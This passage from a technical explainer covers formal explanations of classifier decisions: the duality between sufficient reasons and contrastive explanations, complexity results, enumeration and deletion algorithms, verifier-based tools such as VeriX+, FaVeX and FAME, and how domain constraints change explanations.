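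A complete list of explanations may be too long to write down. Suppose a classifier has 40 features, each 0 or 1, arranged in 20 pairs, and outputs "yes" if every pair contains at least one 1. Consider the instance where every feature is 1. The output flips if both features in some pair change to 0, so there are 20 contrastive explanations, one for each pair. A sufficient reason has to fix one feature from each pair. With two choices per pair, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sufficient reasons, although 20 short rules describe the whole classifier.

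The reverse can also happen. If the classifier instead outputs "yes" when at least one pair consists of two 1s, the 20 pairs are the sufficient reasons. To reach "no", one feature from each pair has to change, so there are 1,048,576 contrastive explanations.

In these two examples, one of the lists is short, so someone who can find it has a compact description of the other. But sometimes both lists are long. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) consider a classifier that outputs 1 if at least half of its yes/no features are 1. With 20 features and an instance that is 1 everywhere, any ten features form a sufficient reason, which makes 184,756 of them. Any eleven features form a contrastive explanation, which makes 167,960. This classifier is a perceptron with equal weights, so checking a single set takes little computation. The lists are long only because there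 are so many ways to choose ten or eleven features from 20.

Lists from trained models can be far shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues examined decisions by XGBoost models on six datasets and computed both complete lists for each decision. The average number of sufficient reasons per decision ranged from 1.8 for a loan dataset to 59.2 for a German credit dataset, and the average number of contrastive explanations ranged from 2.0 to 66.8. These were fairly small problems, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and the researchers kept only ten words per email in the spam dataset to make the computation feasible.

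The theorem also depends on defining a contrastive explanation as a change that leads to any other class. Suppose a lender looks at two yes/no features: whether the applicant's income is high enough (feature 1) and whether her documents are complete (feature 2). It declines everyone whose income is too low. If the income is high enough, it approves applicants with complete documents and refers the others to a clerk. An applicant with low income and incomplete documents is therefore declined.

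Changing her income alone would get her referred, so {1} is the only contrastive explanation, and it is also the only sufficient reason for "decline". To be approved, she has to change both features, so {1, 2} is the only contrastive explanation aimed at "approve". Its minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2}, but {2} isn't sufficient for "decline", because an applicant with incomplete documents and a high income gets referred.

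Ignatiev and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to explanations that allow any other class. A version for a chosen class can be recovered by merging all the remaining classes into one. If the lender's classes are "approve" and "not approve", the theorem applies again, and {1} and {2} are the sufficient reasons for "not approve". Incomplete documents guarantee that the lender won't approve the application, but not that it will decline it.

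The theorem also fails under the relaxed notion of sufficiency from the previous section, but for a different reason. For the classifier that outputs "no" only for (1, 0), with the instance (1, 1) and a required share of 70%, every set of features passes the test except {1}. If we call a set contrastive when the features outside it fail the test, {2} is the only contrastive set. The only minimal hitting set is therefore {2}, but the only minimal set that passes the test is the empty set. Steps 2 and 3 of the proof still hold, but step 1 fails because it requires a sufficient set to stay sufficient when it gains features.

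### Explanations for a class

In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) had already proved a related theorem that does not refer to any instance. They define a global explanation of a class as a minimal combination of feature values that guarantees the class, and a "counterexample" to the class as a minimal combination that guarantees some other class.

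Marques-Silva illustrates this with a decision list that judges whether an animal is a dolphin. If it has gills, the answer is no. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, the answer is yes. If it has neither, the answer depends on its length: no for 4, and yes for 3 or 5.

| Guarantees "no" | Guarantees "yes" |
|---|---|
| Gills | No gills, many teeth |
| Few teeth, length 4 | No gills, length 3 |
| | No gills, length 5 |

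(Marques-Silva lists all of these except the last.) Every combination on the left contradicts every combination on the right by giving some feature a different value. If a combination on the left were compatible with one on the right, some animal would fit both, and the classifier would have to output both yes and no.

The 2019 theorem uses contradicting a combination where the 2020 theorem uses sharing a feature with a set. The theorems also relate different kinds of claims. The 2020 theorem pairs guarantees with possibilities, and a single input can prove a possibility. For example, an animal with no gills, few teeth and length 5 gets "yes", and {length} is a contrastive explanation because changing the length to 4 flips the answer, even though changing it to 3 doesn't. In the 2019 theorem, both sides are guarantees, so no single input can prove a claim on either side.

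### Explanations for every input at once

Bassan and colleagues define another kind of global explanation, a set of features without particular values. A set is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every input in the domain, so knowing an input's values on these features is always enough to know its class. A set is globally contrastive if it is contrastive for every input, meaning that for any input, some change to these features flips its class.

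Applying the local theorem to each input shows that a set is globally sufficient exactly when it shares at least one element with every contrastive explanation of every input. It is globally contrastive exactly when it shares at least one element with every sufficient reason of every input.

There is only one minimal globally sufficient set, whereas a single instance can have several minimal locally sufficient sets. In the five-feature example, {1, 2} and {3} are each sufficient for the instance, but the only minimal globally sufficient set is {1, 2, 3}. Bassan and colleagues prove this uniqueness by showing that the features common to two globally sufficient sets are themselves globally sufficient. A shorter proof starts with every feature for which changing that feature alone flips the class of at least one input. A globally sufficient set has to contain all of these features. They are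 also enough, because if two inputs agree on all of them, we can turn one input into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time, and the class never changes. This assumes that the domain contains all the intermediate inputs.

The same argument shows a small error in an example from Bassan and colleagues. They suppose that {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} are all the contrastive sets of a classifier's inputs, and they give {2, 4} as the smallest globally sufficient set. No classifier can have exactly these contrastive sets. If changing features 1 and 2 can flip some input's class, then changing them one at a time must flip it at one of the two steps, so {1} or {2} would also be on the list. The example would also contradict their own theorem that the minimal globally sufficient set is unique, because {2, 5} shares a feature with each of the three sets, just as {2, 4} does.

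Uniqueness makes some global questions easier than their local counterparts, since there are no alternative sets to search through. The table gives Bassan and colleagues' results for models with yes/no features. A question is in Π₂ᵖ if the same question with its yes and no answers swapped is in Σ₂ᵖ.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features for this input? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
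| Is there a globally sufficient set of at most k features? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature irrelevant to this decision? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this feature irrelevant to every decision? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The third question is hard for diagrams whose branches can rejoin, but for decision trees it can be answered quickly from the list of contrastive explanations. The first column is presented as a result about decision trees, which goes too far for this question.

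Perceptrons show the opposite pattern, since finding a smallest sufficient set is easy for one input but hard globally. Suppose the weights are whole numbers, the threshold is 1,000, and feature 1 has weight 1. This feature can flip the class by itself only if some selection of the other weights adds up to exactly 999. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the same problem that made ensembles of two linear models hard to check. For a given input, the values are known, so no search is needed.

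Global claims also change which kind of explanation has a short proof. A set X is globally sufficient if any two inputs that agree on X get the same class. Like local sufficiency, this is a universal claim, but it is about pairs of inputs. It is still easy to refute with two inputs that agree on X and get different classes.

A set of features Y is globally contrastive if, for every input x, there is an input z that differs from x only inside Y and gets another class. The set {1, 3} is globally contrastive in the five-feature example. The witness (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) proves that the set is contrastive for (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), but not that changing features 1 and 3 can also flip the class of an input with x₂ = 0, for example. Features 2, 4 and 5, the ones outside the set, can each be 0, 1 or 2, so they have 3³ = 27 possible combinations. A checker without access to the rules would need two inputs with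 different classes for each combination, or 54 in all. With 60 yes/no features, ten of them in Y, the other 50 have 2⁵⁰ combinations.

A variant of the formula trick shows that nothing much shorter is enough in general. Let a classifier output "φ(u, y) and z", where φ is a formula with two groups of variables, u and y, and let Y contain the features in y and the feature z. Setting z to 0 always gives "no", so changes within Y can flip every input exactly when, for every u, some y makes φ true. Deciding whether this condition holds is Π₂ᵖ-complete, so deciding whether a set is globally contrastive is Π₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks too.

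Refuting the claim isn't easy either. A counterexample is an input whose class stays the same however the features in Y are changed. Anyone can name a candidate, but to prove that it is a counterexample, they would have to show that the features outside Y are a sufficient set for it.

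## How are explanations computed, and what does an unfinished search show?

Most tools compute explanations through a series of calls to a solver, such as a satisfiability solver or a neural network verifier. In each call, the tool fixes a set of the instance's features, and the solver checks whether some completion of that set gets a different class from the instance. If one does, the solver returns it. One call therefore determines both whether the set is sufficient and whether the features outside it are contrastive. A single call can be slow, so researchers try to make few calls.

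### Removing features one at a time

The deletion algorithm finds a single sufficient reason. It starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value, because the set of all features is always sufficient. It then goes through the features in turn, making one call for each to check whether the other fixed features are sufficient without it. If they are, the algorithm frees the feature permanently; otherwise, it keeps the feature fixed.

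The five-feature decision list outputs plus only if x₃ differs from 1 and so does at least one of x₁ and x₂. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which gets minus, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Feature to remove | Set to check | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3, 4, 5} | Yes |
| 2 | {3, 4, 5} | Yes |
| 3 | {4, 5} | No, (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) gets plus |
| 4 | {3, 5} | Yes |
| 5 | {3} | Yes |

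After five calls, the result is the sufficient reason {3}. Testing the features in a different order can give a different result. If the algorithm tests feature 3 first, it frees that feature because {1, 2, 4, 5} is sufficient. It then has to keep features 1 and 2, and it ends with {1, 2}.

The algorithm never has to recheck a feature it kept. Feature 3 was needed even while features 4 and 5 were fixed, so it would still be needed if they were freed later.

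To find a contrastive explanation, the algorithm instead starts with every feature free and calls the solver to find any input of another class. It then tries to fix each feature in turn at the instance's value, calling the solver each time to check whether the remaining free features can still change the class. Going from feature 1 to feature 5, it fixes 1, 4 and 5 but has to leave 2 and 3 free. The result is {2, 3}, after six calls.

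The witness can save calls. Suppose the first call returns (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). This input agrees with the instance on features 1, 4 and 5, so the algorithm can fix all three at the instance's values without further calls. It then needs only two more calls to check whether feature 2 or feature 3 alone would be enough.

### Why a contrastive explanation takes fewer calls

With m features, deletion takes about m calls to find either kind of explanation. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues pointed out that other algorithms can find a contrastive explanation with a number of calls that grows only with the logarithm of m. Every algorithm that they knew of for finding a sufficient reason needed a number of calls at least proportional to m in the worst case.

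With binary search, a logarithmic number of solver calls can be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 features. The solver first looks for a witness that changes at most 500 of them, no matter which. The next call lowers the limit to 250 if it finds one and raises it to 750 if it doesn't. After about ten calls, the search has found the smallest number of changes that can flip the class, and a witness that makes that many. The changed features are a contrastive explanation because no smaller set can flip the class.

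The same search doesn't work for sufficient reasons. A solver call can find one input that meets certain conditions, but to find a sufficient set of at most 500 features, the solver would have to choose the set and also check all its completions. Showing that a sufficient reason with n features is minimal takes n different inputs, one to show that each feature is needed. An ordinary call returns at most one of these inputs, so if all 1,000 features are needed, the check takes 1,000 calls.

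Making fewer solver calls doesn't always take less time, because a call that has to search for which features to change can be much harder than a call that checks a particular set.

### Finding every explanation of a decision

Listing all the contrastive explanations of a decision is simple in principle. Each time the algorithm finds one, it adds a condition that rules out that set of features and every larger set containing it, then searches again until there are none left. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no comparable way to list sufficient reasons directly. By the duality theorem, the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, so one could list all the contrastive explanations first and then compute the sufficient reasons from them. But if there are a million contrastive explanations, this method may never produce a single sufficient reason.

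They therefore adapted a loop that searches for both kinds together:

1. Propose a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far, skipping any that contains a sufficient reason already on record. If there is none, stop.
2. Call the solver to check whether the proposed set is sufficient.
3. If it is sufficient, record it as a sufficient reason and go back to step 1.
4. If it is not, take the features that the solver's counterexample changes, reduce them to a contrastive explanation, record that, and go back to step 1.

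In the five-feature example, the loop starts with no contrastive explanations, so its first proposal is the empty set. It could then continue like this:

| Round | Proposed set | Solver's answer | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty set | Not sufficient: (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) gets plus | Contrastive explanation {1, 3} |
| 2 | {1} | Not sufficient: (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) gets plus | Contrastive explanation {2, 3} |
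| 3 | {3} | Sufficient | Sufficient reason {3} |
| 4 | {1, 2} | Sufficient | Sufficient reason {1, 2} |

Any set that contains a feature from both {1, 3} and {2, 3} contains either feature 3 or both features 1 and 2. The loop has nothing left to propose, so it stops with both lists complete. It has made four calls to check proposals and four to confirm that the two contrastive explanations are minimal.

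A proposal that turns out to be sufficient does not need a separate test for minimality. Each of its features is the only one in the proposal that belongs to some contrastive explanation already found. Without that feature, the set would contain nothing from that explanation and would no longer be sufficient.

A failed proposal always yields a new contrastive explanation. The counterexample keeps the proposed features at the instance's values, so the contrastive explanation extracted from it shares no feature with the proposal. Every earlier contrastive explanation does share a feature with the proposal, so this one must be new. Each round therefore adds an explanation to one of the lists, and the loop must eventually stop.

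### Six tabular datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues used this loop to compute the complete lists for 17,811 decisions by the XGBoost models from the previous section, which cover six datasets. They reported that more or deeper trees made little difference to the models' accuracy. The solver worked on a logical encoding of the trees, and a second solver proposed the hitting sets. The table gives averages per decision.

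| Dataset | Decisions | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |
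| Spambase (email) | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |

The loop finished for every decision. The slowest took 193 seconds, and the largest number of calls for one decision was 7,829.

Sufficient reasons were longer than contrastive explanations, averaging 1.9 to 7.5 features across the datasets compared with 1.4 to 3.6. Many contrastive explanations had just one feature. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer contrastive explanations because they are shorter, but add that listing them all can take longer because there are more of them.

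The loop is designed so that each sufficient reason takes one call. The remaining calls come to about five to ten per contrastive explanation. This reverses the earlier comparison, in which a sufficient reason took more computation. A sufficient reason takes one call here only because the loop has already found the contrastive explanations that point to it.

### The smallest explanation of a sequence of actions

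The deletion algorithm finds a sufficient reason, but not necessarily a smallest one. A smallest sufficient reason is a smallest hitting set of all the contrastive explanations, so it can be found by searching for such a set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for networks that control an agent over several steps, such as one moving across a grid towards a target.

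At each step the network receives eight features, such as the agent's coordinates and its readings of nearby obstacles, and moves the agent up, down, left or right. A path of 14 steps therefore has 112 features. A set of these features is sufficient if fixing their values forces the agent to take the same action as it originally did at each step.

The direct approach is to copy the network once for each step, connect the copies, and explain the result as one large classifier. But the time a call takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Bassan and colleagues instead search one step at a time for contrastive sets, which needs only one copy of the network, and then work backwards to check whether the changed situation could have arisen.

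Suppose that changing the third feature at step 2 would alter the action there. If this change can occur with step 1 left as it is, the set containing only that feature at step 2 is contrastive for the whole path. If the third feature always keeps its value from one step to the next, it can change at step 2 only if it also changes at step 1, so the contrastive set must include the feature at both steps. If no change at step 1 could lead to the change at step 2, the algorithm discards the set.

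The tests used 931 paths of up to 14 steps, with a time limit of three hours per step. The averages cover only the paths for which a method finished.

| Method | Smallest explanation guaranteed? | Finished | Average time | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large classifier | Yes | 29.8% | 405 s | 14 |
| Trying every explanation, step by step | Yes | 17.9% | 1,396 s | 7 |
| Hitting sets of contrastive sets | Yes | 99.7% | 39 s | 7 |
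| Explaining each step separately | No | 98.3% | 4 s | 35 |

In one case, the smallest explanation for an eight-step path had five features. Four came from the agent's surroundings and position at the start, and one was a sensor reading at the sixth step.

The sizes in the first row are hard to reconcile with those in the third. Two methods that both find a smallest explanation must agree on its size, but the method with one large classifier returned explanations of up to 32 features, while the hitting-set method never returned more than 16. The hitting-set method missed only about three of the 931 paths, which is probably too few to explain the difference. But the gap in completion rates is so large that it probably doesn't depend on whatever caused the mismatch in sizes.

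A version of the deletion algorithm that also works one step at a time took about a second per path and finished for 99.7% of them. Its explanations were minimal but averaged 18 features. Finding a smallest explanation took about 40 times as long, but the explanations were less than half the size.

### What an unfinished search proves

If the deletion algorithm stops early, the features that are still fixed form a sufficient set. In the five-feature example, stopping after two calls leaves {3, 4, 5}, which guarantees the class even though features 4 and 5 aren't needed. If a call runs out of time, the algorithm can keep that feature fixed and move on. The resulting set is still sufficient, but it may include unnecessary features.

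If the enumeration loop stops early, the explanations it has found are still correct, and they constrain the ones it has not found. Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, so no sufficient reason can be smaller than the smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far.

If no two of k contrastive sets share a feature, a sufficient set needs a different feature from each, so it has at least k features. The earlier classifier has 40 features in 20 pairs and outputs "yes" if every pair contains at least one 1. When every feature is 1, each pair is a contrastive explanation. Someone who has found 12 of the pairs knows that every sufficient reason has at least 12 features, though the true number is 20.

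Overlapping sets can also give a useful bound. Suppose three yes/no features decide the class by majority vote, and all three are 1. Changing any two flips the class, so the contrastive explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Each pair of these sets overlaps, but no single feature is in all three, so every sufficient reason has at least two features.

These lower bounds have short proofs. For example, 12 witnesses that change disjoint sets of features prove that every sufficient set has at least 12 features. A checker runs the classifier on each witness and confirms that the sets don't overlap. This works even when it is infeasible to prove that any particular set is sufficient.

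The same argument works in the other direction. A contrastive set must share a feature with every sufficient set, so if there are k disjoint sufficient sets, at least k features must change to flip the class. In the five-feature example, {1, 2} and {3} are disjoint, so at least two features must change. This gives a lower bound on the decision's robustness, but it is harder to check because each sufficient set needs a proof that covers all its completions.

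An unfinished search can also show how much larger a sufficient set could be than the smallest possible one. If the search has found a sufficient set of 30 features and 25 disjoint contrastive sets, the smallest sufficient reason has between 25 and 30 features. Searching further can reduce the size by at most five features, so it is worthwhile only if that reduction would matter.

An early stop is more informative if the loop always proposes a smallest hitting set. The first sufficient reason it records is then as small as any, because its size equals the lower bound. In the trace above, that reason was {3}, found in round 3. Without this policy, the loop might have proposed {1, 2} in that round instead.

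Searching for contrastive explanations from smallest to largest also helps. Once the solver confirms that it has found all those with at most three features, any set of features that includes at least one from each and leaves at most three features free must be sufficient. Otherwise, the free features would contain a contrastive explanation that the search had missed.

Ignatiev and colleagues searched in this order on images of handwritten digits, where they could not compute a complete list. For 100 random images from their test with real and fake digits, they took the 100 smallest contrastive explanations of each decision, which together covered about 60 of the 784 pixels on average. They compared these with the same number of pixels that SHAP weighted most heavily. On average, 40% of the pixels were in both sets, compared with about 8% expected by chance. For a model that tells the digits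 3 and 5 apart, the overlap was 60%. So even a partial list can help explain why a sampling method highlights certain pixels.

We can infer less about features missing from a partial list, because a feature that appears in none of the explanations found so far may still appear in one the search hasn't reached.

### Testing pixels in batches

For neural networks, each call goes to a verifier and can take minutes. The tools described here make the calls easier by narrowing the domain. Each free pixel may differ from its value in the instance by at most a small amount ε, so a completion always looks much like the original image. A set that is sufficient in this sense may no longer be sufficient if the free pixels change by more than ε.

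The VeriX+ tool speeds up the deletion algorithm by testing many pixels at once. It first checks whether it can free half of the pixels together. If so, one verifier call replaces hundreds. If not, it splits the batch in two, tries the halves, and keeps splitting until it has tested any remaining pixels individually. The result is the same as testing one pixel at a time in the same order. If the verifier decides every call, VeriX+ returns a set that is sufficient within ε and from which no pixel can be dropped.

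The order in which the search tries the pixels can greatly affect the size of the explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) compared several orders on a traffic-sign network with only 20 ReLU neurons. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with the order from VeriX (the predecessor of VeriX+), 357 with VeriX+'s order, and 352 with the paper's own order. The better orders start with the pixels that seem least able to change the class, judging by quickly computed bounds on the network's scores.

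FaVeX, De Palma and colleagues' tool, also saves work between verifier calls. Consecutive calls usually differ by a single pixel, so FaVeX reuses the cases into which the verifier split the previous problem. It also takes the input that came closest to flipping the class in the previous call and tries varying only the new pixel. It switches from batches to single pixels once batches stop succeeding.

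On a digit network with 20 neurons, each explanation took an average of 183 seconds with single pixels, 65 with batches and 21 with FaVeX. On a traffic-sign network with 100 neurons, the averages were 688, 477 and 30 seconds. On each network, the three methods produced explanations of the same size because they used the same order. De Palma and colleagues ran all three with the same verifier, so the times compare search strategies rather than the original VeriX and VeriX+ programs.

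### When the verifier runs out of time

De Palma and colleagues report that earlier tools had found minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. On larger networks, many calls time out, and the deletion algorithm keeps the pixel whenever one does. The resulting explanation is sufficient, but nobody knows how many of its pixels are needed.

They tested this on two larger networks, one with about 24,600 ReLU neurons and one with about 230,000, with a limit of 60 seconds per call. With ordinary deletion, the verifier found no counterexamples for either network, so every pixel in the explanations was kept because the verifier timed out.

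They therefore propose sorting the pixels into three groups:

- Invariants are pixels that the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the class.
- Unknowns are pixels for which the verifier timed out.
- Counterfactuals are pixels for which it found a counterexample.

The main change is that unknown pixels now vary along with the invariants in later calls, rather than staying fixed. This gives the verifier more room to find counterexamples. The explanation consists of the unknowns and the counterfactuals, which together are sufficient within ε.

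| Neurons | Images | Pixels, ordinary deletion | Time | Pixels, three groups | Of these, counterfactuals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | Digits | 248 | 45 min | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| 24,600 | Photographs | 461 | 2.5 h | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | Digits | 452 | 4 h | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
| 230,000 | Photographs | 731 | 7.1 h | 733 | 467 | 109 min |

The figures are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. Training had also made the networks robust to small changes, which usually makes verification easier. Even so, an explanation for the larger network contained more than half of a digit image's 784 pixels. De Palma and colleagues argue that the counterfactual pixels are the informative part. In one of their examples, these pixels trace a change that would turn one digit into another.

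A feature labelled counterfactual may still be superfluous in the explanation, because its counterexample may also change unknown features. This happens in De Palma and colleagues' own example, a network with nine features. Ordinary deletion proves that {6, 7, 9} is sufficient, but the new method returns {6, 7, 8, 9}, with feature 7 labelled unknown and feature 8 labelled counterfactual. Since {6, 7, 9} is sufficient, feature 8 is superfluous, and its counterexample must also change feature 7.

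This result also fails to meet the paper's formal definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove that any further feature could join the invariants. In the ordinary run, the verifier had proved that feature 8 could join them. The counterexamples establish that removing any one of the counterfactual pixels leaves a set that isn't sufficient by itself, but they don't establish that the full set is sufficient.

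### Freeing many features with one bound

It is unsound to save time by testing all the features separately, in parallel, and freeing every one that passes. In the five-feature example, features 1 and 3 can each vary alone without changing the class, but varying both can lead to plus. However, if changing a single feature can flip the class, that feature belongs to every sufficient reason, so an algorithm can safely fix all such features at once.

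Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, present a sound way to free many features together. Their tool replaces the exact verifier with quick linear bounds from CROWN. For each rival class i, the bounds limit how far its score can rise above the score of the instance's class when the features in a set A vary:

lead of class i ≤ bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ (over j ∈ A)

Here bᵢ is the bound on the rival's lead at the instance, normally negative, and cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can add to it. If the right side is at most 0 for every rival, FAME can free all the features in A.

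Suppose that two rivals trail by at least 10 and 20 points. Freeing feature 1 could narrow the first rival's gap by up to 2 points and the second's by up to 8. Feature 2 could narrow them by up to 7 and 4, and feature 3 by up to 3 and 3. Freeing all three could narrow the first rival's gap by 12 points, which is more than 10, so one of them has to stay fixed. FAME calculates the largest share of either rival's gap that each feature could close, and first frees the feature for which this share is smallest. That is feature 3, which could close 30% of the first rival's 10-point gap. FAME then frees feature 1 and keeps feature 2 fixed.

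Choosing the largest possible set of features is a knapsack problem, in which each feature takes up some of a limited capacity. FAME's simple rule came within nine features of the optimum on average in a single round, and it ran about 9 to 13 times faster than an exact solver.

The bounds become looser when more features can vary, so FAME computes them for inputs that differ from the instance in at most m features. It tries different values of m and frees the largest batch of features it finds. It then recomputes the bounds with those features free and repeats. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually.

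The result is always sufficient within ε, because the bounds never underestimate a rival's lead. But it is minimal only relative to the bounds, which may be too loose to show that a remaining feature can vary. Getting a minimal explanation in the usual sense requires running VeriX+ with an exact verifier on the features that are left.

Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ themselves and compared the tools on four small networks that its developers had trained. The fully connected networks have two hidden layers of ten neurons. Sizes are average feature counts, and times are in seconds.

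| Network | VeriX+ alone | Time | FAME alone | Time | FAME, then VeriX+ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

FAME doesn't guarantee a minimal set, but it can still find a smaller set than VeriX+ does, because a minimal set needn't be the smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but they were larger for the fully connected traffic-sign network. For the same network, the average explanation had 243 features after one round of freeing and 333 after repeated rounds. Further rounds can't make an explanation larger, so the two averages may not cover the same images.

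FAME was also tested on ResNet-2B, a compact network used to benchmark verifiers, with 1,024-pixel photographs and an ε of 2/255. VeriX+ with its exact verifier ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed about 6 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which adds the tests of individual pixels. Adding these tests can't reduce the number of freed pixels, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. The average explanation consists of about 548 or 783 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on which figure is right.

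## What changes when only realistic inputs count?

In most of the examples so far, the domain has contained every combination of allowed values, including some that never occur in life, such as a husband who has never married. Leaving those inputs out changes which claims are true. A sufficient set has to guarantee the class for every completion, so a set that wasn't sufficient can become so when some completions are removed. A contrastive set stops being contrastive if the smaller domain contains none of its witnesses.

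Suppose we restrict the five-feature decision list to inputs where x₁ = x₂, which cuts the domain from 243 inputs to 81. The instance (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) still gets minus. An input still gets plus only if x₃ is not 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is not 1, but now x₁ and x₂ can only change together.

Holding feature 1 at 1 therefore also holds feature 2 at 1, and rule 1 gives minus. So {1} is now sufficient, which it wasn't before because the completion (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) got plus. The set {2} also becomes sufficient, and {3} still is. The old witness (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) breaks the new rule, as does every other witness for {1, 3} or {2, 3}. Features 1, 2 and 3 must now all change to reach plus, as in (0, 0, 0, 1, 1).

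| | Full domain | With x₁ = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {1, 2} and {3} | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| Contrastive explanations | {1, 3} and {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The two lists in the right-hand column still determine each other, because the proof of the duality theorem works for any domain, but both lists must come from the same domain. For example, {1} is a sufficient reason in the smaller domain and {2, 3} is a contrastive explanation in the full domain, and they share no feature.

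*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* proves that part of this pattern holds in general. Every sufficient reason for the full domain contains one for the smaller domain, as {1, 2} contains {1}. Every contrastive explanation for the smaller domain contains one for the full domain, as {1, 2, 3} contains {1, 3}.

The reverse can fail in both cases. Suppose three yes/no features decide the class by majority vote, and the instance (1, 1, 0) gets "yes". The only sufficient reason is {1, 2}. If features 1 and 2 are always 1 in realistic inputs where feature 3 is 0, then {3} also becomes a sufficient reason, even though its value is a vote for "no". A contrastive explanation can also disappear. Suppose a classifier outputs whether the number of 1s is odd. For (1, 1, 1), changing any one feature flips the answer, so each feature alone is a contrastive explanation. If realistic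 inputs must satisfy x₁ = x₂, features 1 and 2 can only change together, which keeps the number of 1s odd, so {3} is the only contrastive explanation left.

In practice, nobody has an exact description of the realistic inputs. If the description omits some of them, a set may look sufficient although an omitted input breaks the guarantee. A realistic witness still proves that a set is contrastive. If the description covers all the realistic inputs but also admits impossible ones, a witness may be impossible. A set that is sufficient over this wider domain is still sufficient over the realistic inputs, though it may contain more features than necessary.

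### Rules that every input must obey

One way to restrict the domain is to write down rules about which values can occur together. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives an example in which a classifier decides which students to interview based on the courses they took. One student took courses P and A but not L. Without any rules, the only sufficient reason for interviewing her consists of all three facts. But P is a prerequisite for A, so anyone who took A also took P, and the reason doesn't need to include P.

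Rules can also come from data. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* treated each feature in turn as if it were the class, and searched for short if-then rules that predict it without exception in the training data. Across 62 versions of 24 datasets, it found about 2,000 rules per dataset. The table shows how the rules affected the average size of the smallest explanation of each decision by boosted trees, the kind of model that XGBoost trains.

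| Dataset | Sufficient reason, no rules | With rules | Contrastive explanation, no rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Checking a witness now also means testing it against every rule. This is quick even with 2,000 rules, but the rules have to be right. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for everyone who is married, and a low income for any other man whose record doesn't list him as a husband. One man's record lists him as separated and "not in family". His marital status, relationship and sex together are the sufficient reason for predicting a low income.

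Some married men live apart from their families, and the classifier predicts a high income for them. The rule that men who are not in a family are always separated wrongly excludes these men. Under that rule, the man's marital status becomes redundant because his sex and relationship appear to guarantee a low income. The rule also excludes the realistic witness in which only his marital status changes to "married", so the contrastive explanation has to include his relationship as well.

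The researchers' learned rules were about 99% accurate on average when tested on held-back data, but a domain that enforces all of them may still exclude many real people. If 2,000 rules each fail for 1% of people, the average person breaks 20 of them, although a few unusual people may account for most of the failures. To limit this risk, the researchers' tool reports which rules a sufficient reason depends on. It removes the rules one at a time, checks whether the reason is still sufficient without each one, and leaves the user with only the necessary rules to review.

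Even correct rules can produce odd explanations. If a classifier reads only feature 1 and the rule is x₁ = x₂, then {2} can be a sufficient reason for its decision. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous and show that there can be a huge number of them. Suppose a classifier reads only the last of 21 yes/no features, and a rule makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. If every feature is 1, any ten of the other 20 form a sufficient reason. There are 184,756 of these superfluous reasons, in addition to the reason that contains only the last feature.

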